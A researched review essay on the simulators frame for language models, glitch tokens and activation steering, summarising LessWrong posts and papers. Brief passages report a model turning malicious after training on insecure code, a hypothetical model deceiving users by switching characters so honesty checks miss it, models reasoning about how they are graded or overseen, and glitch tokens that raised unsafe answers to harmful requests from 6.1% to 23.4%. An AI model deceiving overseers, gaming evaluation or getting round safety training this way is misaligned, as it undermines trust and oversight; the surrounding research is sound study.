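In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, posted in April, Yudkowsky (2023) asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. Somewhere online there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but predicting the primes requires factoring the product, which can be enormously harder. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if these models ended up thinking as humans do. He rejected the word "Simulators" along with "Imitators" in his last line, but did not discuss janus's argument.

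The first half of this is correct, and janus had already made a similar point, that a model could learn to do more than the most capable person in its training data. The second half is less certain. One reply under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted that the task has no ceiling at human level but disputed the conclusion Yudkowsky drew from that. Another commenter pointed out that perfect prediction is far out of reach. For a model with limited power, following the steps of human thought may be a good way to predict human text, so experiments are needed to find out how such models think.

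Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a related objection in a review of the post. He took a simulation to be a calculation that moves a system forward step by step, and he doubted that models predict text mainly by simulating its writers' minds in this way. An actor playing a historical figure also does a lot of thinking that the figure never did. Habryka had seen readers conclude from the post that models could never outperform humans, because they only simulate them, which has turned out to be false. He had also seen readers conclude that making models larger was safe, because it would only make the simulations more faithful.

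Charlie Steiner, another user of the site, disagreed with Habryka about what the simulation was. He read janus as saying that the simulation is the text itself, growing one token at a time, and not that the network contains a small working model of a person. Shanahan and colleagues likewise took no position on what happens inside the network. Steiner's reading fits most of the post and makes it easier to defend, but it also makes the post's claim much weaker. Habryka asked what such a weak claim could rule out, since AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, also works through a game one position at a time. Steiner answered that nobody can give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen and have it continue in Carlsen's style.

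That difference is real, and it gives the frame some predictive content. To guess what a base model will write, one can ask what sort of source most probably produced the text so far, and what that source would write next. One participant in the discussion called this a good first approximation, though it fails where the source could do something the model can't, such as factoring a very large number. Another reader complained, fairly, that "it was simulating someone who would say that" doesn't explain how a model came to say anything. The frame helps people write prompts and avoid certain confusions, but it doesn't explain the mechanism at all, which Nanda and Lieberum had worked out for their network. janus largely agreed, and wrote in their own review that the post mostly contains obvious points and supplies words for them.

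### What reinforcement learning changes

Almost all the models people use today have had extensive post-training, much of it reinforcement learning. Whether they are still simulators depends on how that training changes them, a problem janus discussed in the comments soon after publishing the post.

Developers who train a model on human ratings often add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer *x*, let *r*(*x*) be the answer's reward, and let β be the weight of the penalty. If training ran to perfection, the new probability of the answer would be proportional to

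*p*(*x*) × *e*^(*r*(*x*)/β)

When β is 1, this has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. Training would then be equivalent to telling the simulator one more thing about the character it should play. But janus noted that Anthropic had used a weight of about 0.001, which amounts to applying the same evidence a thousand times. Suppose a friendly answer starts with a probability of 1% and the evidence favours it by two to one. One update raises it to 2%, ten raise it to 91%, and a thousand make every other answer practically impossible. Real training also stops well short of perfection, so janus expected other features of the process to matter a lot. For these reasons, janus did not assume, even in 2022, that such training leaves a simulator intact.

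The evidence since then is mixed, though much of it favours the view that the Assistant is a character built from older material. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with security flaws, and it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person, because such a person would slip flaws into someone's program. Training on the same flawed code does not have this broad effect when the user openly asks for insecure code. This fits their explanation, because writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice. The explanation is good, but they offered it for results that other researchers had already found surprising, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

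Three studies from 2026 examined the connection more directly. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* studied directions in activation space that correspond to character traits. Directions extracted early in pre-training still changed the same traits when used to steer the post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* reports that emotions can be read from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of post-trained models, and presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. This second result is weaker evidence because it comes from measurement alone.

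*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that when models were trained only on third-person stories about human characters, their Assistant took on traits from the characters it resembled. This is what one would expect if the Assistant is just another character to the model. But it doesn't quite fit the picture of a simulator that keeps its characters separate, because a story about somebody else is not direct evidence of what the Assistant is like.

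The clearest evidence against the strict version comes from Marks and colleagues themselves. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign an easy probability problem on heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible on tails. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result, and the model has to continue it. A pure predictor should give heads and tails about equal probability, because the user flips the coin, not the Assistant. Claude gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The preference for the more agreeable task held over many versions of the test, whereas Claude's base model typically stayed near 50%. Post-training had therefore changed what the model predicts even where the Assistant isn't speaking.

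Assistant models still show some simulator behavior. When the same researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though it were part of a data file for a programming notebook, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. The simulator frame is still a good description of base models and a partial description of the assistants built from them.

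How partial it is matters for safety. Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions. At one end, the model has no aims of its own and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, or, in a comparison janus had also made, like the laws of physics. At the other end, the model is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. Most of the evidence about reused traits fits both positions, because such a creature would also need to know how to play the Assistant.

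They also describe a possibility in between, where training teaches the model to switch characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case the system deceives its users although neither character lies, so checking each character's honesty would not reveal the deception.

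More reinforcement learning could make such mechanisms more common. Programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without them. Marks and colleagues did not find their model any less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could become less useful. OpenAI has found that reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities made o3 and later models reason more about how someone might grade or oversee the task. This reasoning concerns something outside the story that the prompt sets up. It might be a trait of the Assistant, who has good reason to suspect a test, or it might come from something that a description in terms of characters leaves out.

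## Glitch tokens: the SolidGoldMagikarp posts of February 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found glitch tokens by accident during two months of work in SERI MATS on a way of generating prompts. They reported the method and these very odd strings in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, which they posted on 5 February and called a work in progress. They described the failure these tokens caused as previously undocumented, although a few people had already remarked on the SolidGoldMagikarp token in public.

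In Rumbelow and Watkins's method, a researcher chooses a completion, and a program looks for the prompt that makes the model most likely to produce it. Programs that do this for images change each pixel a little at a time, but a token can't be changed gradually into another. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore adjusted the embeddings, which are numbers, and kept them close to the embeddings of real tokens. This depends on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings. They checked this with k-means, a standard method that sorts points into clusters, each around its own average.

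Most clusters made sense. But when they looked up the token nearest to each cluster's average, the same few strings kept appearing, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The leading space is part of the token.) Usually the string did not belong to the cluster. Many of these tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's token list, tokens are on average about 1.0 away from that central point, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 away. They had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings.

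Geometry helps explain this. Suppose ordinary tokens all lie at a distance of 1 from the central point, and a cluster's average lies 0.5 from it. If the cluster's members spread out from their average at right angles to the line joining it to the central point, each is √(1² − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 from the average. A token at the central point is only 0.5 from the average, so it is nearer than any member.

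### What the models did with them

Rumbelow and Watkins found little about the strings on Google, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". Because ChatGPT had no adjustable settings and seemed to change from day to day, they moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and prompted it with twelve wordings of a request to repeat a string.

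Instead of complying with the request, the model often replied that it couldn't hear. Sometimes it gave another word, such as "idiosyncrasy" for "guiIcon", or a different glitch token. It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and " petertodd" with a hyphenated statement that nothing is fair in this world of madness.

The answers also varied at temperature 0. Temperature sets how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At 0 the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Yet " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding was responsible. Computers round the numbers in these long calculations, and the tiny errors can differ between runs. They almost never matter when one token is clearly ahead, but if "not" and "a" have nearly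 equal scores, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the sentence follows from that choice.

To find more such tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat every token on the list. That left a few thousand suspects. They gave these to ChatGPT in batches of 50, which left 374. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The second group was mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". Rumbelow and Watkins admitted that the category had no clear boundary, and later studies have not solved this problem.

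It was also easy to read too much into the strange replies. In a comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), a reader described giving GPT-3 a list of the tokens and telling it they were a language that something had invented to describe itself. GPT-3 replied with a speech by a powerful being. Somebody suggested a control, and the same request without the tokens produced a similar speech by a "sentient being", so most of the drama came from the wording of the request.

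### Why some tokens go untrained

In the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a possible, partial explanation, which has held up well. It starts with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, a method that starts with the smallest units in a sample of text and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. A string that is common enough in the sample becomes a single token.

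SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user in r/counting, where members count upwards together, one number per post, and post very often. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reports that one member, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there. The token " davidjl" probably comes from that username. Such names were evidently common in the sample. Tokens are numbered in the order the tokenizer created them through merges, so "GoldMagikarp", number 42,202, came before " SolidGoldMagikarp", number 43,453.

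OpenAI then trained the language models on other, more carefully selected text. If that text leaves out the counting pages, token 43,453 rarely appears in it. The token's embedding began as random numbers, and training on so few examples does little to make them informative.

When someone types the name into a chat, the tokenizer replaces it with token 43,453, and the model receives that token's embedding, not the letters. A made-up word is much easier for the model to repeat because the tokenizer breaks it into familiar pieces that the model can copy one by one.

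A reader of the second post noticed an effect that fits this account. ChatGPT could repeat the word rawdownload without quotation marks, but replied "LL" when the word was in quotation marks. Directly after a quotation mark, the word becomes the single token 30,905, while after a space the tokenizer splits it into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download". The reader's friend thought the quotation marks might instead cut the word off from its context. The reply was that the tokenizer explanation had held over large numbers of prompts.

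In the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for why untrained tokens should sit near the centre. The second post, a day later, showed that in GPT-2-XL they tended to be as far from the centre as possible, so being central can't be what makes a token glitch. It suggested that the embeddings had stayed close to their starting values, and that these values differed between models.

A third post, on 14 February, was about where the strings came from. Many were from online shops and computer games, including the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. *Glitch Token Catalog* reports that a later search of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, found the source of all but two of the strings still unexplained.

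Other people had started using the tokens by then. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, also posted on LessWrong on 9 February, describes how a researcher prompted several GPT-3 models with them. An instruction-following model tended to fail in the same way as the base model OpenAI had made it from, so the failures could be used to identify the base model.

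A LessWrong reviewer later argued that the first post matters for alignment because it shows how alien a language model can be on inputs unlike its training data. The reviewer thought this should make people slower to dismiss other dangers as science fiction. The first point is right, but the second is a stretch, since a model's failure on a token it never learned is no evidence that it has learned dangerous goals.

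### The change to ChatGPT

On 14 February, nine days after the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched and could now repeat the strings. In the comments under the second post, Watkins wrote that the change had happened overnight and that the GPT-3 models in OpenAI's Playground, a page for developers, were as glitchy as before.

OpenAI had therefore changed something that affected ChatGPT but not the older models. Outsiders cannot tell whether it retrained the model, replaced it or filtered the input. The timing suggests that the post prompted the change, but ChatGPT's answers had already been shifting before then. Asked to repeat " Smartstocks", it first answered "Followers", then "406" a couple of weeks later, and by the time of the post it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

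The change did not solve the problem in OpenAI's later models either. In June 2023, Willison noted that GPT-4 still read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

### Finding under-trained tokens automatically

Asking a model to repeat every token is slow, and judging by eye which answers are weird doesn't transfer well between models. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo, who worked at the AI company Cohere, replaced most of this work with measurements of the model's weights. They cited the first two posts as earlier attempts and gave the tokens a more exact name, "under-trained tokens".

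One of the two kinds of indicator they used was the length of a token's input vector. Many models store this vector separately from the one used to score the token as output. During training, the input vector changes only when the token appears in the text, except that weight decay may shrink it at every step. If each step shrinks it by 0.01% and the token never appears, less than 0.01% of its original length is left after 100,000 steps. An unusually short input vector therefore suggests that the token was rare in training.

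GPT-2 and some other models use the same vector for both purposes, which calls for a different test. Let *h* be the model's final vector at some position, *p* the probability it gives to a token there, and η the size of a training step. Basic gradient descent then changes the token's output vector by

η(1 − *p*)*h* if the token was the right answer, and −η*ph* if it was not.

For a token that is never the right answer, only the second case occurs. All such tokens get pushed away from the model's typical final vector, and so they end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo took some tokens that they knew to be unused, averaged their output vectors to get a reference *u*, and measured how far the vector *v* of every other token pointed away from it:

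distance = 1 − (*v* · *u*) / (|*v*| |*u*|)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A token with a small distance is a suspected glitch token.

An indicator ranks the tokens but doesn't provide a cutoff between problem tokens and normal ones. Land and Bartolo therefore tested the most suspicious 2% with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% every time. They left out tokens that hold only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer can never produce from text.

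They checked the method on OLMo, a model whose training data is public. The indicators tracked how often each token had occurred in training, for common tokens as well as rare ones. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed. Testing only the top 2%, or 993 tokens, had already found 175 of those.

They tested 24 models, and every one had some under-trained tokens. The usual share was between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. These are some of the results:

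| Model | Where its token list came from | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Made for GPT-2 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | Taken from GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX | Built from the model's own training data | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's list for GPT-4, extended | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's list for GPT-4, extended further | 2,450 | 1.6% |

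GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer but were trained on different text, and OLMo has nearly eighteen times as many bad tokens. This is the best evidence for the explanation in the first post. GPT-J and GPT-2-XL differ in the same way. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed bad token for GPT-J but not for GPT-2, although it comes from GPT-2's tokenizer. The figure for Qwen is probably too low, because 83% of the candidates that Land and Bartolo tested for that model failed, and they would surely have found more below the cut-off.

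Very little text can create a bad token. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, is public, and Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single document showing how long a Java variable name can be. Another file, with solutions to a word game, produced a token for a dialect of Swiss German.

They couldn't measure the weights of closed models, so they guessed which tokens were suspicious and asked the models to repeat them. Some fragments from the tokenizer for Claude 2 caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3. All of OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens that had failed in open models with the same token list. GPT-4o has a new list, with new bad tokens that seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

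The method's second indicator works only if someone supplies known unused tokens. The 1% threshold is also strict, so a token can pass the test and still cause errors in ordinary use. One practical result of the study was that Google's Gemma team fixed a fault in its tokenizer after Land and Bartolo reported it.

### Later methods and newer models

Several other groups built detectors at around the same time. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that GlitchHunter, which Li and colleagues tested on seven models and 182,517 tokens in total, looks for dense clusters of embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins found the first glitch tokens in a similar way. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two more detectors. GlitchProber looks for unusual attention patterns and activations in the middle layers, and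 GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next-token prediction most uncertain. All of these need access to a model's internals, but *AnomaLLMy* (2024) was aimed at models such as GPT-4, whose embeddings OpenAI has not published.

Forum users have kept searching by hand too. In January 2025, one of them filtered the vocabulary of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 down to 70,698 tokens and asked the model to repeat each one twice. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* lists the results. When the user asked who "John Nameeee" was, the model identified him as John McCain or John the Baptist, among others. DeepSeek's reasoning model r1 sometimes treated a glitch token as the marker that ends its private reasoning, and then continued with confused text.

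In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used glitch tokens to investigate GPT-5, a closed model. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-oss, which shares its token list with GPT-5, so Finke could pick out suspicious tokens from the open model and try them on the closed one. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word for "people" in Malayalam, an Indian language. It could also roughly translate some very rare tokens, including phrases from adult websites, and Finke concluded that those phrases had been in its training data. The translations are good evidence by themselves, because Finke used the length of the tokens' embeddings only to choose which ones to test. A commenter rightly objected that this length depends on many things besides how often a token occurs, and the rare tokens here had unusually long embeddings where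 one would expect short ones.

How common glitch tokens are in 2026 depends heavily on the definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counted a token as a glitch if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that standard, between 12% and 20% of the vocabulary were glitch tokens in each of ten models. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 17%, about forty times what Land and Bartolo had found in Llama 3 8B, which has a token list of the same size. Nearly all the extra tokens must be milder cases, like those Rumbelow and Watkins called merely confused. For more than a quarter of their glitch tokens, some models failed only at counting characters.

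People now also use "glitch token" for faults unrelated to under-trained tokens. Tang and colleagues name Claude Opus 5 as an affected model, but the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, is about a message that refers to text below but doesn't include any. Claude sometimes responds by writing the missing text itself, as a base model would. The definition in LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023) makes this confusion easy because it covers any token that causes anomalous output.

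The more useful part of *GlitchPatch* is a repair that leaves the model and its tokenizer unchanged. After the tokenizer finishes, Tang and colleagues replace each bad token with better-trained tokens that spell the same text, which they choose beforehand by testing several on the model. Deleting the merge that creates a bad token, the more obvious repair, can stop the tokenizer from building ordinary words. Without the bad token "rastructure", for example, it can no longer build "Infrastructure". The replacement method fixed 85% of the glitch tokens by their broad definition, without affecting the normal ones.

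They also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model they tested. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests before the repair and 6.1% after it. The wording was the same both times, so most of the unsafe answers depended on how the tokenizer had split the text.

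## Steering a model by adding activations: the GPT-2-XL post of May 2023

Before they worked on language models, Alexander Turner and his colleagues studied a small network that guided a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They recorded its activations on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference from the activations in later runs, the mouse behaved as if the cheese wasn't there. In May 2023 they reported that much the same method worked on GPT-2-XL, using pairs of short prompts instead of mazes.

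Turner's team called the method activation addition, and coined "activation engineering" for the wider practice. Other researchers had already steered language models with added vectors, but had found each one by optimisation. Activation addition only required running the model on two prompts, so anyone with the code could try a new idea in minutes.

### The algorithm

The user chooses two contrasting prompts, a layer, and a number called the coefficient, which sets the strength of the effect. The procedure has five steps:

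1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at every position, just before the chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position. The result is the steering vector.
4. Multiply it by the coefficient.
5. Start a new run on the text to be continued, add the scaled vector to the first few positions just before the same layer, and let the run carry on.

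If *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the two recordings, *h* is the residual stream in the new run and *c* is the coefficient, the model continues from

*h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

The post's first demonstration used "Love" and "Hate", layer 6 of the model's 48, and a coefficient of 5. The text to be continued was "I hate you because". GPT-2-XL reads "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" needs a space after it. The model also receives a marker at the start of every text. With two invented numbers per position instead of the real 1,600, the calculation looks like this:

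| Position | First prompt | Second prompt | Difference | Times 5 | New run | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | marker (3, 3) | marker (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | marker (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| 1 | "Love" (2, 0.5) | "H" (1, 0.7) | (1, −0.2) | (5, −1) | "I" (1, 2) | (6, 1) |
| 2 | space (0.6, 0.4) | "ate" (−0.6, 0.2) | (1.2, 0.2) | (6, 1) | "hate" (−2, 1) | (4, 2) |
| 3 | | | | | "you" (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
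| 4 | | | | | "because" (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

The marker cancels out because attention only looks back, so the first position has the same activations whatever follows it.

The model predicts the next word from the last position, "because". The addition doesn't change that position directly, but attention in later layers carries the change there. Suppose one of those layers adds the average of positions 1 and 2 to "because". Without steering, that average is (−0.5, 1.5) and "because" becomes (−0.5, 3.5). With steering, the average is (5, 1.5) and "because" becomes (5, 3.5). If the following layers use the first number as a measure of affection, the model will continue the text affectionately, even though it still contains the word "hate".

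Adding the vector to the last position worked badly. When the team did this with a wedding vector and the text "I went up to my friend and said", the five most likely next words included "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer", which suit a wedding but can't follow "said". The team concluded that the model needs some room to recover from the change.

The second prompt also mattered. Adding the activations for "Love" alone, with a coefficient of 10, produced rather unloving text, and subtracting the activations for even a blank space helped. This is probably because the activations for "Love" also contain much that is unrelated to love, such as information about the text being one word long. Subtraction removes whatever the two prompts have in common.

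### What the post showed

Without the vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team picked this completion from 30 attempts because they wanted something striking and free of profanity. For the other examples, they showed the best of three. They disclosed this selection and published code that reproduces the full results, but the examples still make the method look more dependable than it was.

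A more ambitious vector, which subtracted blank spaces from "Bush did 9/11 because", led the model to write that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison. Another came from two sentences, one placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the other placing it in France. The post's three continuations with this vector sent the tower's visitors to the Vatican, to Florence and to the French Quarter of New Orleans. Slightly different wordings of the two sentences worked much less well, and the team couldn't say why. "Anger" minus "Calm" made replies angry, but the same words in lower case, with a space before the first, had little effect. The lower-case vector was not unusually short, so its length didn't explain the weak effect.

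The post also listed failures. The team spent an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and didn't find one. They tried to instil a rule that the model should follow the word "goose" with a particular shriek, and got garbled shouting about geese. Large coefficients had unpredictable effects. One wedding vector wrecked the model's grammar at a coefficient of 100, whereas the anger vector still gave fairly coherent text at 2,000. Each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so even an enormous vector cannot produce enormous numbers in later layers, though it does drown out nearly everything else. This explains how the model could stay coherent with the anger vector, but not why the wedding vector wrecked its grammar at a much lower coefficient.

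The team ran several checks on whether the vectors had specific effects. A random vector of the same magnitude as the anger vector didn't change the character of the text. The team also took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. This didn't make the text noticeably angrier, so the steering vector depended on processing in the first 20 layers and didn't just act like an extra word in the prompt.

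The best evidence came from perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text it is reading. GPT-4 wrote one set of sentences about the wedding industry and another about shipping. Adding a "weddings" vector at any layer from 10 to 17 lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity on the wedding sentences without raising it on the shipping ones. Adding the vector before layer 9 raised perplexity on the shipping sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence also lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences, but raised it on the shipping ones. The team acknowledged that this was a poor stand-in for prompting, because nobody would write a prompt that way.

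These results show that an added vector can have a strong and fairly narrow effect on one model. They are weaker evidence that the method can control anything as complicated as a value. When the team measured the wedding vector's effect on the text "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the word "wedding" contributed over 30 times as much to the change in the model's predictions as any other token. Turner hoped that developers might one day adjust a model's alignment by adding a "be nice" vector with a coefficient of 3. The team acknowledged in the post that the method might instead be good only for cute changes of style, and most of their evidence was closer to changes of that kind.

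### What changed in the paper

In August 2023 the work became a paper, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Gavin Leech, who had not worked on the post, wrote the main text from it and designed new experiments. He spent 190 hours on the paper across all its versions, which gives some idea of how much more work a paper takes than a post.

The new tests counted results instead of relying on hand-picked samples. With the wedding vector added at its best layer, again layer 6, the model wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without the vector. The tests also covered general knowledge, using fill-in-the-blank questions such as what a salad spinner removes from food, and the vector had almost no effect on the answers. Weddings were a favourable case, however, and when Turner and colleagues later tried a range of single-word topics at a coefficient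 of 2, relevance rose by between 5% and 25%.

A 2024 version went further and claimed the best results to date on two standard tasks, making text less toxic and turning negative text positive. The second claim was weaker than it looked because the methods were compared on different models and with different sampling settings. Activation addition succeeded 67% of the time on Llama 3, while a rival method called PREADD succeeded 62% of the time on an older model, OPT. On OPT, activation addition succeeded 56% of the time. PREADD was also much better at turning positive text negative.

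The paper's next version, written for the 2025 ICLR conference under the title *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, withdrew the claim. Its abstract states plainly that the method does not achieve the best results. Turner and colleagues explained that stronger methods had since come out, and that standardised tests had shown no consistent advantage. The strongest competitor was language model arithmetic, which combines the outputs of several models, with a classifier added to it:

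| Test | Unsteered | Activation addition | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on a standard set of prompts (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| Toxicity on posts from 4chan's /pol/ board (lower is better) | 0.323 | 0.305 | 0.205 |
| Disfluency on the /pol/ posts (lower is better) | 19.3 | 48.0 | 18.7 |
| Positive film reviews continued negatively (higher is better) | 0.207 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
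| Negative film reviews continued positively (higher is better) | 0.200 | 0.349 | 0.459 |

The third row shows the worst result for activation addition, which made the text far less fluent while barely reducing its toxicity. The method still beat a plain prompt on both film review tasks, where prompting scored 0.265 and 0.246.

An earlier version includes thanks to an anonymous reviewer at ICML, another large conference, so the paper was reviewed there as well. Leech's own page still lists the paper as a preprint, which suggests that neither conference accepted it. In May 2026 the website of MATS, the mentoring programme earlier called SERI MATS, still displayed the old abstract with the withdrawn claim.

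### From one pair of prompts to many

The result from a single pair of prompts depends heavily on chance, as the trouble with "anger" and "calm" had shown. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by averaging over many pairs. Turner was a co-author, so the method descends directly from the post.

They worked with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other does not. Each question gives a pair of texts that differ only in the letter of the chosen answer. Rimsky and colleagues recorded the activations at that letter, subtracted, and took the mean over *n* pairs:

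*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

They then added *v*, or subtracted it to reduce the behaviour, at every position after the user's prompt, not just at the start of the text.

Averaging helps because each difference contains both the behaviour and noise specific to that question. If the noise is independent across pairs, averaging divides it by the square root of the number of pairs, so 80 pairs reduce it to about a ninth. Another 240 pairs would only halve what is left. This fits *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao et al., 2025), which found little further benefit beyond about 80 examples.

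On the chat versions of Llama 2, the vectors changed behaviours such as flattery and making things up, in both multiple-choice answers and open-ended writing. They had a further effect when added to fine-tuning or a written instruction, and they slightly reduced general ability. The paper, whose method grew out of the post, won an award at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, but the post's own paper didn't get similar academic recognition.

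Other groups made vectors for narrower tasks. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) took the activations for a request with an instruction and subtracted those for the same request without it. The resulting vectors made models follow constraints such as a required output format more closely. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee and colleagues (2025) achieved something like the conditional behaviour that had failed with the goose. Their system can apply a rule such as refusing any input about hate speech, by using the activations to detect the topic and adding the steering vector only when the topic is present. The surrounding program therefore handles the condition, whereas in the post it was meant to be part of the vector.

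*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, automated the search for steering vectors. A researcher supplies the name and description of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy. A language model then writes instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions likely to bring it out. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for answers that show the trait and for answers that don't.

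Chen and colleagues measured how far a model's activations point along a persona vector to detect when a chat is drifting towards the trait and to identify training examples likely to produce it. To limit an unwanted trait such as malice, they added its vector during fine-tuning. If the vector already supplies the malice that the training examples call for, training changes the weights less to produce it. The developers then remove the vector, and the finished model is less malicious than it would otherwise have been. This did less harm to the model's general abilities than subtracting the vector after fine-tuning.

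### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

For a while, enthusiasm for these methods exceeded the evidence. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the wider field, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) suggested that working on a model's internal representations may be more effective, interpretable, data-efficient and flexible than changing its inputs or fine-tuning it. Most early papers did not make the comparisons needed to tell whether it is more effective.

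*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, which Joschka Braun and colleagues posted on the Alignment Forum in 2024, collected reasons to doubt steering vectors. One was a finding by Tan and colleagues that the same vector can strengthen a behaviour on some inputs and weaken it on others, which an average can hide. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that results also vary between models. It tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models, many of which showed no improvement. Those methods are related to activation addition but not identical to it, so the result is stronger evidence against generalising from a few models than against Turner's technique.

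Better prompts for making the vectors don't seem to make steering reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of building the training examples by combining an explicit instruction, five worked examples and a filled-in answer. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported that seven such types all worked on average, but all often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs, and none was clearly the best. Steering worked better for behaviours where the differences between the paired activations all pointed in roughly the same direction, which a researcher can check with little effort before relying on a vector.

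Hao and colleagues found that contrastive steering vectors worked reliably only on inputs like those used to make them. The vectors also worsened overall perplexity, and adversarial inputs could reverse their effect, though steering degraded larger models less.

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, put steering, prompting and fine-tuning side by side on 500 concepts. Prompting beat every steering method in the original comparison, and fine-tuning came second. Some newer methods have since overtaken prompting on AxBench's own score. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, asked what that score leaves out. It combines three marks from 0 to 2, for how clearly a reply expresses the concept (*C*), how relevant it is to the request (*I*) and how fluent it is (*F*):

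score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

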